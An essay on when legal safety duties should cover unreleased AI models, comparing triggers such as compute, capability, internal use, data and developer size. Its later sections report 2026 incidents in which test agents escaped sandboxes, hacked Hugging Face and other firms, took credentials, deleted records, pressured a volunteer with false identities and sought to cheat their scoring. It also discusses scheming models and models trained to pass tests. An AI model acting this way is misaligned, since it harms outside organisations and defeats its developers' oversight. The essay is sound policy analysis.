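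Those duties are heavy for a university. Education is one of the Act's high-risk areas, so the group would need a risk management system for the whole life of the software, including after publication, when the doctoral student who built it might have left. It would also have to document its data and design choices and deal with cybersecurity. Fines can reach €15 million for breaking the high-risk rules and €35 million for prohibited kinds of AI, and Wernick and Meding say universities can be fined as well as companies.

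Much academic work would fall outside these rules, because the main duties cover only prohibited systems, high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A research group that sorts pictures of galaxies, for example, could publish its model without having to meet those duties.

The best reply to Wernick and Meding is that a university isn't engaged in commerce when it publishes a paper. Under EU guidance, officials should judge commercial activity case by case, and occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists usually don't count. Wernick and Meding answer that reading "commercial" narrowly would exempt public bodies from the Act, even though many high-risk systems are for public work such as policing and border control. This answer isn't wholly convincing, because the Act also applies when an organisation puts a system into service for its own use. A police force could therefore remain covered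 even if a free academic upload didn't count as commercial.

They reject two other arguments that the Act doesn't cover publishing AI systems. The first is that freedom of science protects publication. They reply that the Act contains specific research exemptions and publication isn't one of them. The second is that the Act is product safety law and so covers only finished products. They reply that it also protects fundamental rights, and that it may be impossible to say when an AI system is finished, since it can keep adapting after deployment. They concede to people who think the law should restrict research that some systems shouldn't be published, but they want safeguards designed for science.

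Wernick and Meding think enforcement against research organisations is unlikely to be a priority. They expect the damage to come from caution, with university lawyers advising against publication because the rules are unclear. They want the European Commission to clarify the rules or the EU to amend them. They also want research institutions that must comply to get the same concessions as small companies.

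One of their suggestions in the meantime is to publish only a model's weights, without the interface that turns the model into a "system", because the high-risk duties apply to systems. This might work legally, but it could make the research less safe. A researcher can take down an online demonstration, whereas anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them and remove the safeguards.

A research exemption that ends at publication gives universities a reason to keep their models private. A group that shares a modest model so that other scientists can check it may take on duties it would have avoided by not sharing, while a large company can do years of product research in private before the same duties begin. Openness is a poor measure of danger, and an exemption based on size or capability would treat universities more sensibly.

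### Constitutional objections in the United States

American opponents of early duties can also appeal to the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the lawsuits that two policies might provoke. The first is approval regulation, under which developers would need approval to train a model, release its weights or offer access to it. The second is research classification, under which the government would make some AI findings secret, as it does with the design of nuclear weapons. Mark and Scher consider both policies sound, so they aren't looking for reasons to abandon them.

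Mark and Scher start with what counts as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish an encryption program he had written as an academic project. The courts sided with him because he was using the code to communicate ideas. Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss. It probably doesn't protect weights, since people don't use those billions of numbers to communicate with each other. But the *Bernstein* decision isn't binding, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech.

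Classification is the most vulnerable to a constitutional challenge. A government order forbidding a scientist to publish a finding would be a "prior restraint", a ban on speech before it happens, which courts presume is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test that came out of the case allows such a ban only if publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

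The government has met that standard at least once, in 1979, when a district court stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. No higher court ruled on the case, because the government dropped it after a newspaper published similar material. Mark and Scher doubt that speculation about future AI would meet the standard. They wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI, whereas everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

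Approval rules are more likely to survive in court. Courts treat a licensing scheme as a milder, administrative form of prior restraint, and can accept it if it has clear standards, quick decisions, a right to go to court, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. If a safety test measures behaviour, such as whether a model seeks power, the government needs only to show that the rule is substantially related to an important interest. A test of whether a model will write instructions for a biological weapon is harder to defend because it concerns the content of text, so the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think the government could show this, and point out that in 2010 the Supreme Court let it ban legal training for terrorist groups even when the training was for peaceful purposes.

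Constitutional protection doesn't favour research in general, because it is strongest for publishing papers and algorithms and weakest for adjusting the weights of a private model. A law that made a company secure its weights and test its internal models would leave its scientists free to publish. The roadmap from a16z raises a separate problem, which is that courts may strike down reporting duties that are unduly burdensome or force companies to disclose controversial information.

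The objections from administrative law may matter more in practice. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* in 2022, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. In 2024, the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could license frontier models or classify AI research. A president couldn't safely rely on the Defense Production Act instead, since its main purpose is to secure supplies for national defence.

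Even with a new law, the agency would be slow. A significant rule can spend up to 90 days in review at the White House budget office, then 30 to 60 days open for public comment, then up to 90 more days in a final review. That is up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for about six weeks before the company announced it, so a rule written in response to a model like that could come out after the model's successor does.

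Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from several of these steps. Supporters of a research exemption could reasonably reply that the steps are meant to prevent hasty mistakes, and that an agency that can't keep up with research shouldn't regulate it. But these steps delay detailed technical rules far more than a simple duty that Congress writes into the statute, such as keeping a record of each risk assessment.

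### Whether existing law is enough

Perault argues that existing law already prohibits most harmful conduct, with no exception for AI. He favors technical training for prosecutors over new rules on innovation. The a16z roadmap likewise says AI should not be a "liability shield" and would let states keep hearing tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongful injury.

Liability law is an attractive way to address the risks of experiments. An injured outsider can sue whether or not the developer meant to release the model. Liability doesn't require officials to set a threshold of computing power or predict the results of research. Developers know their own experiments best, and the prospect of paying for damage gives them a reason to be careful. A company that rents out chips or runs safety tests can also make proper isolation a condition of its contract.

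Each of these laws has gaps, though. The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to people who get into a computer knowingly or intentionally. If engineers tell a model to attack a practice target and it attacks a real company instead, they can say they never intended that. Contracts bind only the people who sign them, and the attacked company probably hasn't signed one.

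That leaves negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues think companies underestimate its force. They cite a 1932 case in which a US court found a tugboat inadequate because it had no working radio receiver. Most tugboats at the time had none, but a receiver was cheap compared with the cargo the tug lost. A court could reason the same way about an AI company that skips a precaution because its competitors skip it too.

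Courts might decide which precautions are reasonable by using voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST suggests that developers have a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses unacceptable risk. Kierans and colleagues argue that many companies may already be in breach of their duty of care because they appear to have no such plan. They are predicting how judges would rule, and a company could answer that NIST presents the guidance as optional. Still, their argument shows that liability can apply to development, as long as somebody brings a case.

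To sue, a victim has to discover the harm and connect it to the developer. Kierans and colleagues describe this difficulty in medicine, where patients may be unable to show whether a doctor or an AI system made the mistake, even though the doctor was supervising the system. With an unreleased model, the victim may not know that the model exists, and the developer holds the records.

To help victims get evidence, the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have let courts order developers of high-risk systems to hand it over, and would have presumed a breach of duty if they refused. The EU abandoned the proposal in 2025. The AI Act gives regulators access to developers' documents, but it doesn't give victims the same access. Liability therefore works best when developers also keep records in advance, even though it is supposed to replace that sort of record-keeping.

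Liability also gives a company too little reason to prevent damage that it couldn't pay for. A company worth $500 billion might plan an experiment with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so society would gain from any precaution that removed the risk for less than that. But the company can't pay more than it has, so its expected loss is only $500 million, and if it cared only about money, it would refuse to spend more than that on safety. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof", and the problem gets worse as the possible disaster gets larger.

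The nuclear industry handles this with a cap on liability. Kierans and colleagues explain that the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 sets the cap at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims of an accident get money quickly and investors know their exposure, but the cap doesn't limit the damage from a meltdown. Nuclear operators can also be liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators' own security was inadequate, which would be a useful precedent for cases where model weights are stolen. However, the United States doesn't rely on liability alone to keep reactors safe, and also requires them to be licensed before they operate.

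Kierans and colleagues want the duty of care to begin during development, with thorough documentation and outside review. They argue that this would help responsible companies, since good records would give them a defence in court. The proposal may appeal less to a company whose records would show that it ignored a warning. Liability also cannot compensate people killed in a catastrophe, so it is a much better answer to a break-in at a software company than to an engineered pandemic.

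### Making society more resilient

If neither early rules nor later lawsuits can prevent every disaster, it makes sense to limit the damage from those that happen. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say it must become central. They want a broad range of defences, with alignment as only one part. The essay announces the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research organisation, and sets out four theses behind its work.

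They regard advanced AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed of society's transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on technical progress. They therefore disagree with people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle, including industry critics who focus on slowing AI down. They also disagree with people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them.

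Kapoor and colleagues think institutions provide stability but need serious reform. In medicine, for example, AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years. They want to go further than many people do and ask whether drug testing could become faster and more efficient, and how regulators would have to change. They accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time, but object when protecting the status quo becomes a goal in itself.

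The four theses leave open when a developer's safety duties should begin. A supporter of free research could conclude from them that public effort is better spent on hospitals, software and regulators than on policing experiments. Resilience has the advantage of working whatever the source of the danger. A hospital with up-to-date software and working backups is better protected against a public model, a stolen one, and a research agent that has escaped its sandbox.

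But defenders also need to know what to prepare for. If an unreleased model can find flaws in software that hospitals use, the developer may be the only one who knows how urgent the repairs are. A duty to test that model and warn the people who can fix the flaws would make society more resilient, and it would have to apply before release.

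## The case for covering only the riskiest unreleased work

Imposing safety duties from the start of training would cover huge numbers of experiments that couldn't hurt anyone, while exempting all research could leave out a model that a company's staff rely on every day. The middle position is to apply duties only to unreleased work above some threshold, leaving most experiments exempt.

*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage from training to deployment. Read literally, that would require independent testing of a ten-person firm's model for reading invoices as well as OpenAI's models. A scope that broad would burden the small firm, and officials who received ten thousand assessments of harmless experiments would have less time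 for the few that mattered.

David Sacks's complaint about the October draft bill was also about scope. People who hold the middle position agree with him that a law needs a limit on what it covers, but it is hard to choose the criterion for that limit.

### Apollo's case for governing internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* covers a company's internally used models only if they are highly advanced and have broad capabilities. It leaves out small, specialised models because most are unlikely to cause severe harm inside a company. However, it includes small models that monitor larger ones, presumably because a dangerous model could act unnoticed if its monitor failed.

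Apollo argues that companies want these systems to automate the work of their researchers, who are their scarcest and most valuable workers. A company that does this will pull ahead of its competitors, and its lead will help it pull further ahead. Apollo thinks this could lead companies to release less, and that some of the best systems may only ever be used inside the company that made them.

Apollo worries most about two dangers. One is that a company might unknowingly give AI research to a "scheming" model, meaning one that covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Such a model could gain access to more and more of the company's resources while helping to build its successors. The other danger comes from the company itself. If AI research sped up enough out of public view, a few people could gain enormous power before any government noticed, and Apollo fears this could disrupt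 democratic institutions.

Both dangers require a very capable model that is already in use inside a company, so Apollo's argument supports duties for a few systems much better than for every training run. Apollo also deliberately says little about misuse, such as an employee using a model to plan an attack.

Apollo wants companies to test for scheming before internal use and to give staff different levels of access according to need. It also wants them to set up a board and a team to oversee internal deployment, share key safety information with selected government agencies, and plan with governments for emergencies. It says it addresses these recommendations to companies because of its report's scope, not because of a view about who should ultimately act. Apollo also reviewed more than 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could be read to cover internal use. But developers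 would struggle to comply with a duty that depended on a broad reading of "deploy" or on whether a model was "highly advanced", so the law would need to define more exactly when the duty applies.

### Computing power

The usual proposal is to identify the riskiest systems by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. This is the only measure of a model's power available before training starts. A developer knows roughly how many chips it will use and for how long, so it can tell in advance whether a run will cross the threshold.

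Anthropic's figures suggest that this threshold is in the wrong place. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many of these models used considerably less, and some advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, the total includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training, so Anthropic didn't get below the threshold by leaving out a stage.

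Kaplan's statement, however, is about released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that his charts also show three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. It is unclear from the statement whether those three exceeded 10^26. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, points out that the statement is also consistent with Anthropic's largest released models exceeding that threshold. So the threshold may still cover the strongest systems while leaving out others that are nearly as strong.

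The Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly foresaw this, warning that more efficient methods could bring riskier models under the 10^26 threshold. It noted that DeepSeek's latest models were already below it, although US government testing had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models. It also expected the major laboratories still below the threshold to cross it soon, but a year later Anthropic had advanced the frontier with models that stayed below it.

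Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOPs. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects this threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's security failure of July 2026, outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California had taken the position that the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

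A lower computing threshold would help only until methods became ten times more efficient. Meanwhile, cheaper chips would push more ordinary companies over it. A fixed threshold therefore misses more dangerous models and covers more harmless ones over time.

Developers could also avoid the line on purpose, most simply by stopping at 9 × 10^25, or by starting from an existing model and counting only the extra training. To address this, SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the extra training used enough computing power and cost more than $10 million (ETO AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*). Training a model to stop refusing requests costs far less. But if a law added the original model's total to every adapted copy, a student who adapted a large public model on a single computer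 could be above the line.

Kaplan discusses a different number, pretraining loss, which measures how well a model can compress text after its initial training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not pass each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more chips, so it avoids the main problem with 10^26. However, it doesn't measure the effects of reinforcement learning, when models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to hack.

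*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), an expert study that informed SB 53, also advised against looking only at computing power, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*. Computing power still helps identify runs that deserve a closer look, but it is much less useful for deciding which ones are safe to ignore.

### Measured capability

A capability trigger is closer to what people worry about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers specify in advance which abilities would pose intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One such ability, which Anthropic's policy assesses, is helping with biological weapons. Duties would then apply to a small model that could give such help, but not to an enormous model that could only translate novels.

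Developers find out how capable a model is only after training it. If a developer never tests an exploratory model, no result exists to trigger a duty, which gives a careless company a reason to test less. The law would need another trigger to determine who must test and when, so capability works better as a second trigger than as the only one.

Companies could also manipulate the results. Kwon and Casper mention that companies might train models to pass the tests, which here would mean scoring low enough to avoid further duties. A company could also get a low score more innocently, by testing a model without the tools its staff normally give it.

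Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that nobody has a proper scale for AI capability. One extra degree Celsius is always the same increase in temperature, but one extra point on an AI benchmark can be a small improvement or a large one. Benchmarks also measure things related to capability rather than capability itself.

Lewis's objection is a smaller problem for a threshold than for Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would apply to models with "significantly greater capabilities". A regulator doesn't need a scale of intelligence to decide whether a model can break into a well-defended network, just as a driving examiner doesn't need a scale of driving talent to decide whether someone can park. But under the waiting period, people would argue about what counts as "significantly" greater, since there is no agreed unit for measuring the increase.

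### Extent of internal use

Apollo's argument most directly supports a trigger based on use. California and New York have already moved toward one by requiring large developers to review their risk assessments when they decide to use a model "extensively" inside the company. But as Kwon and Casper point out, neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of employees, the hours of use, or how much the company depends on the results. A developer could describe a model as still in testing for months while its engineers used it all day.

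Kwon and Casper call this a gap in scope, and better drafting would only partly close it, because research and operational use overlap. When a company uses a model to help build its successor, that use is both operational and experimental. The EU's AI Act faces the same difficulty, since it exempts research done before a system is put into service but counts a developer's "own use" as putting a system into service.

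They suggest two ways to make the trigger clearer. A law could base it on the model's function, meaning whether the company relies on the model's work, whether the model can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. Or the law could set a threshold for the total computing power the company has used to run the model. Computing power is easier to verify but a worse guide to danger. A model that corrects spelling in every employee's email might quickly exceed a threshold that a single agent with control over the company's servers might not reach.

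It is also hard to measure how much a company depends on AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would provide a good deal of information about Anthropic as a whole, but they wouldn't show which model should trigger a duty.

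A legal duty shouldn't depend on a percentage that invited experts can't agree on. METR had unusually close access when it prepared its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but reported that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain.

Permissions are a better basis for the trigger, because a model either can launch training runs and edit the company's code or it can't. A company could still split the work among several lightly used copies, so the law would have to count copies of the same model together. No version of this trigger would cover a powerful model that nobody was using, even though a thief could steal it.

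### Hazardous subject matter or data

Some small models are worrying because of what they learn. A start-up could train a model on virus genomes to predict which mutations help a virus spread. The model might use a tiny fraction of the computing power a chatbot needs and have only three users. Apollo's focus on broad, highly advanced systems would exclude it.

A trigger based on data would cover this model before training, since the start-up knows what data it has collected. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, is a precedent. It required developers to report most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

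This approach works much less well outside biology. Almost every general-purpose model learns from code, and the same code that teaches a model to repair software also helps it attack software. A rule about "hacking data" would cover either nearly every model or almost none. Loss of control isn't a subject that developers could remove from the data.

The word "mainly" also makes the law easy to avoid. A developer could mix its virus data into a much larger collection of ordinary text, leaving biology as only 2% of the total. The law could instead list particular kinds of dangerous data and apply to any substantial amount of them. It would still cover many people who design vaccines, so the first duty should be light, perhaps a short assessment and secure storage.

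### The size of the developer

Company size is the easiest trigger to check because companies already record their revenue. SB 53 reserves its heavier duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators raised that threshold from $100 million, which a California Assembly analysis lists among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Revenue is an odd measure for unreleased work, though. A research company that sells nothing has no revenue, however many billions its investors have given it, so it could train a frontier model without ever reaching the threshold.

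Spending would be a better criterion. A Michigan bill would cover any developer that spent at least $100 million in the past year and $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026) describes a proposed California measure that would base coverage on scale and on whether a company does substantial AI research in the state. Reason Foundation worries that if five or ten more states each invent a definition, companies will find the rules very hard to follow.

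A size threshold protects universities and small firms from paperwork, but the most dangerous models don't always come from the largest developers. California's legislature acknowledges in the law's findings, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

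A large company could also pay an independent start-up to run its riskiest experiments, and counting subsidiaries together wouldn't prevent that. And if company size were the only trigger, the law would cover everything a large company did, including a toy model trained in an afternoon.

### Five systems compared

The table uses a simple version of each trigger. The computing threshold is 10^26 operations, and the size threshold is $500 million in revenue. The capability trigger requires a test result showing that the model gives serious help with a biological attack or cyberattack. The internal-use trigger applies when staff rely on the model for important work, and the data trigger applies to a substantial amount of dangerous biological data. In the table, the university has adapted a small public model to mark exams, the frontier laboratory earns billions, and "the biology model" refers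 to the start-up's virus model.

| Unreleased system | Computing power | Measured capability | Internal use | Subject or data | Developer size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University's small fine-tuned model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier laboratory's exploratory run | Only if very large | Unknown until someone tests it | No | Usually not | Yes |
| Reduced-safeguard test copy of a frontier model | Only if the original's training counts and exceeds the line | Probably | No | Only if its data include enough dangerous biology | Yes |
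| Model that staff use heavily | Possibly not, on Kaplan's figures | Probably | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Start-up's small biology model | No | Only if tests cover its speciality | No | Yes | No |

No single trigger classifies all five systems sensibly. None of them covers the university's model, which is the result nearly everyone wants. Developer size is the only trigger certain to cover the exploratory run and the test copy, but it would also cover the intern's toy model. Only the data trigger reliably covers the virus model.

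A law's coverage therefore depends on how it combines triggers. SB 53's heavier duties apply only to developers with both a large training run and large revenue. If any one trigger were enough, the law would miss few dangerous systems, but large companies would face full duties for trivial experiments.

It would make more sense to start with the triggers that are easy to check and save the heavier duties for those that are harder to check. Large developers, and anyone with listed biological data, would make a short assessment before training. Heavier duties, such as outside testing, would begin once a model showed a dangerous ability or received powerful permissions. The intern would fill in a standard form, and the company would have to examine its coding agent thoroughly.

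### Models that keep changing

The table treats each system as fixed, but internal models often change, which is the second gap Kwon and Casper identify. Public products have versions, partly because customers dislike sudden changes. A company can adjust an internal model every day, connect it to new tools, and make several copies that develop separately. There may never be a clear point when an experiment becomes a working system. Anthropic's Model 2, an exploratory version that was heavily used, belongs in two rows of the table.

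Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and then makes small changes to it throughout February. By March the model may have very different abilities, even though the company never considered any single change important enough to report. Quarterly reports, which California and New York require, would eventually mention the model but might describe a version that no longer existed. Under Europe's code of practice, developers should reassess a model after important changes, but they decide which changes are important.

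A law could reduce this problem by making developers compare each version with the last one they fully assessed, instead of with the previous day's version, so that small changes add up. It could also list events that always require a new assessment, such as giving a model the power to launch training runs.

The third gap is that nobody outside the company, including regulators, can observe an internal model, whereas customers and independent researchers notice when a public one behaves strangely. A regulator may need a company's records to find out whether the company has crossed a threshold, but it can demand those records only from companies that have crossed it. New York makes large developers register, so officials know which companies to ask but not which models to ask about. Kwon and Casper think whistleblowers may be the only reliable source of information about violations.

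Developers could at least report their figures when a model comes close to a threshold as well as when it crosses one. A regulator would then notice if the same company kept stopping at 9 × 10^25.

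## Whether unreleased systems have harmed outsiders

Where to set a threshold, or whether to exempt research altogether, depends partly on whether unreleased models have harmed anyone outside the companies that make them. When METR listed the possible dangers in January 2025, it could only make predictions. Since July 2026 there have been real cases, which developers, a government institute and outside investigators have described in some detail. In all of them, models got into other people's computer systems. There is much less evidence of stolen weights or employees misusing models.

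### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had broken into part of the site's infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents carried out the whole attack, moving through several internal clusters of machines over a weekend. The company detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools that sort security alerts, but it didn't know whose model was responsible.

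On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had carried out the break-in during an internal test of their hacking ability. Most of the activity came from the research prototype, which OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model of about the same scale, also took part. OpenAI had reduced both models' safeguards to measure the most they could do. It has since deactivated and encrypted the prototype.

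OpenAI meant each agent in the test to work alone and without internet access, but both restrictions failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had been given impossible exercises and were looking for a way to cheat. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. OpenAI's scoring didn't include the check they were trying to get around, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

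According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained credentials for its internal systems, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild the affected machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. It found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. When it announced the attack, it was still checking whether the intruder had reached any customer or partner data.

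The incident also involved other companies to a lesser extent (two, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*). OpenAI says the agents took control of an application that someone was running on Modal, a cloud platform. It also found that the agents had used four accounts on four outside services, two of them only to read information.

### The warning signs

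In May, OpenAI was using reinforcement learning to train several research models that it didn't intend to release. Some of their tasks required online files that the agents had no permitted way to reach. By 26 May, agents had found a way onto the internet and were leaving one another messages on an internal service. A team at OpenAI noticed both around that time.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents had crashed the internal service by overloading it. OpenAI's security team took it offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on 7 July. The agents regained access to the internet the next day.

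Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Over the following week, agents turned to OpenAI's network, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they eventually gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure. OpenAI noticed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the breach. It connected the two events on 20 July and told Hugging Face. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders handling the July outage hadn't understood the messages between agents, and that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

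On 13 May, an agent in an OpenAI training experiment used a stranger's exposed Hugging Face login to look for a file. On 26 May, agents in another research run used several such logins to create a repository on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July intrusion, and there is no sign that it did lasting damage. It still matters to the argument over timing, because OpenAI's models were using outsiders' accounts during training about two months before the test that made the news.

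The July intrusion is unusually well documented because the victim, the developer and an outside team have all written about it. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and read agents' unedited reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR says that any important removals are noted there. The outside team mostly studied 7 to 13 July. Its remit excluded the events in training, the attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's response, so the account of the missed warnings comes from OpenAI alone.

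### Anthropic's four incidents

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic started searching its records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes its review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs.

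All six runs were exercises in which the model had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the environments. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Claude Opus 4.7 caused the most serious damage. In four runs, it attacked the same real company, which happened to share a name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 made harmful software publicly available for about an hour, and the software ran on 15 real systems. One of these belonged to a security company, and the model then accessed more of that company's infrastructure.

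The third model was an internal research prototype. Anthropic didn't intend it for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

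The fourth incident came to light in August, while Anthropic was gathering records for METR to examine. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) dates it to January, making it the earliest of the four, and says it involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first search had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of training, testing and other work, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found nothing else as serious. This result is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests, because the first search also relied on AI and missed a break-in.

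The September assessment also says that Opus 4.7 downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which is worse than the July account suggested. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its models seemed to mistake the real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic now says it shouldn't have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

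Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and made it clearer that its surroundings were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence that its surroundings were real was unambiguous. In July, the best evidence that newer models were behaving better was that the research prototype had stopped its attack. That may have been luck, since the prototype continued the attack in most of the reruns.

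### The British and Meta incidents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident in late July, which it reported in early August. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, it had deliberately given the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

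In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure a volunteer to accept it, but the volunteer refused. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, and its investigators found no real-world harm. But they say that in several cases the outcome depended on people being careful, and no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

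Meta's case is less well documented. Citing unnamed sources, Mann reported in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the other company's internal systems. Pardesi, Sultan and Dey reported for Reuters that Meta then confirmed to reporters that one of its models had exploited a weakness in an outside service during a test. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, which called it the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed.

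Anthropic's four incidents and Meta's therefore all happened in environments built by one company. The five break-ins were separate, but they are weaker evidence of an industry-wide problem than five unconnected failures would be. They do show how one contractor's mistake can affect several developers at once.

### Theft and insider access

None of these incidents involved stolen weights, so they provide little evidence about theft, the main reason for starting duties when training starts. The closest known case concerns Claude Mythos Preview. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. The group kept using it, apparently not for hacking, and gave Bloomberg a live demonstration.

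The Next Web also reports that someone working for an Anthropic contractor appears to have been involved. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond the contractor's environment.

This was unauthorised use of a model on someone else's computers. It was a serious lapse, but Anthropic could end it by closing the accounts. The case is imperfect evidence for duties before release, because the access began on the day Anthropic released the model, though only to selected partners. It is relevant to unreleased models because it involved a contractor. Outside workers handle some models well before any announcement, so the same kind of lapse could happen earlier.

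Testing organisations are targets as well. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to publicly available models in March and used a lot of its credits. In May, attackers tried and failed to reach its internal data. METR believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. However, organisations like METR often have early access to unreleased models, and a developer's own security can't protect what those organisations hold.

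None of these cases is a confirmed theft of an unreleased frontier model, but that is only limited reassurance because a competent thief would keep the theft secret. Still, METR's warning about theft remains a prediction, while agents have now acted on their own in some cases, as METR also warned.

### Leaky sandboxes or missing safeguards

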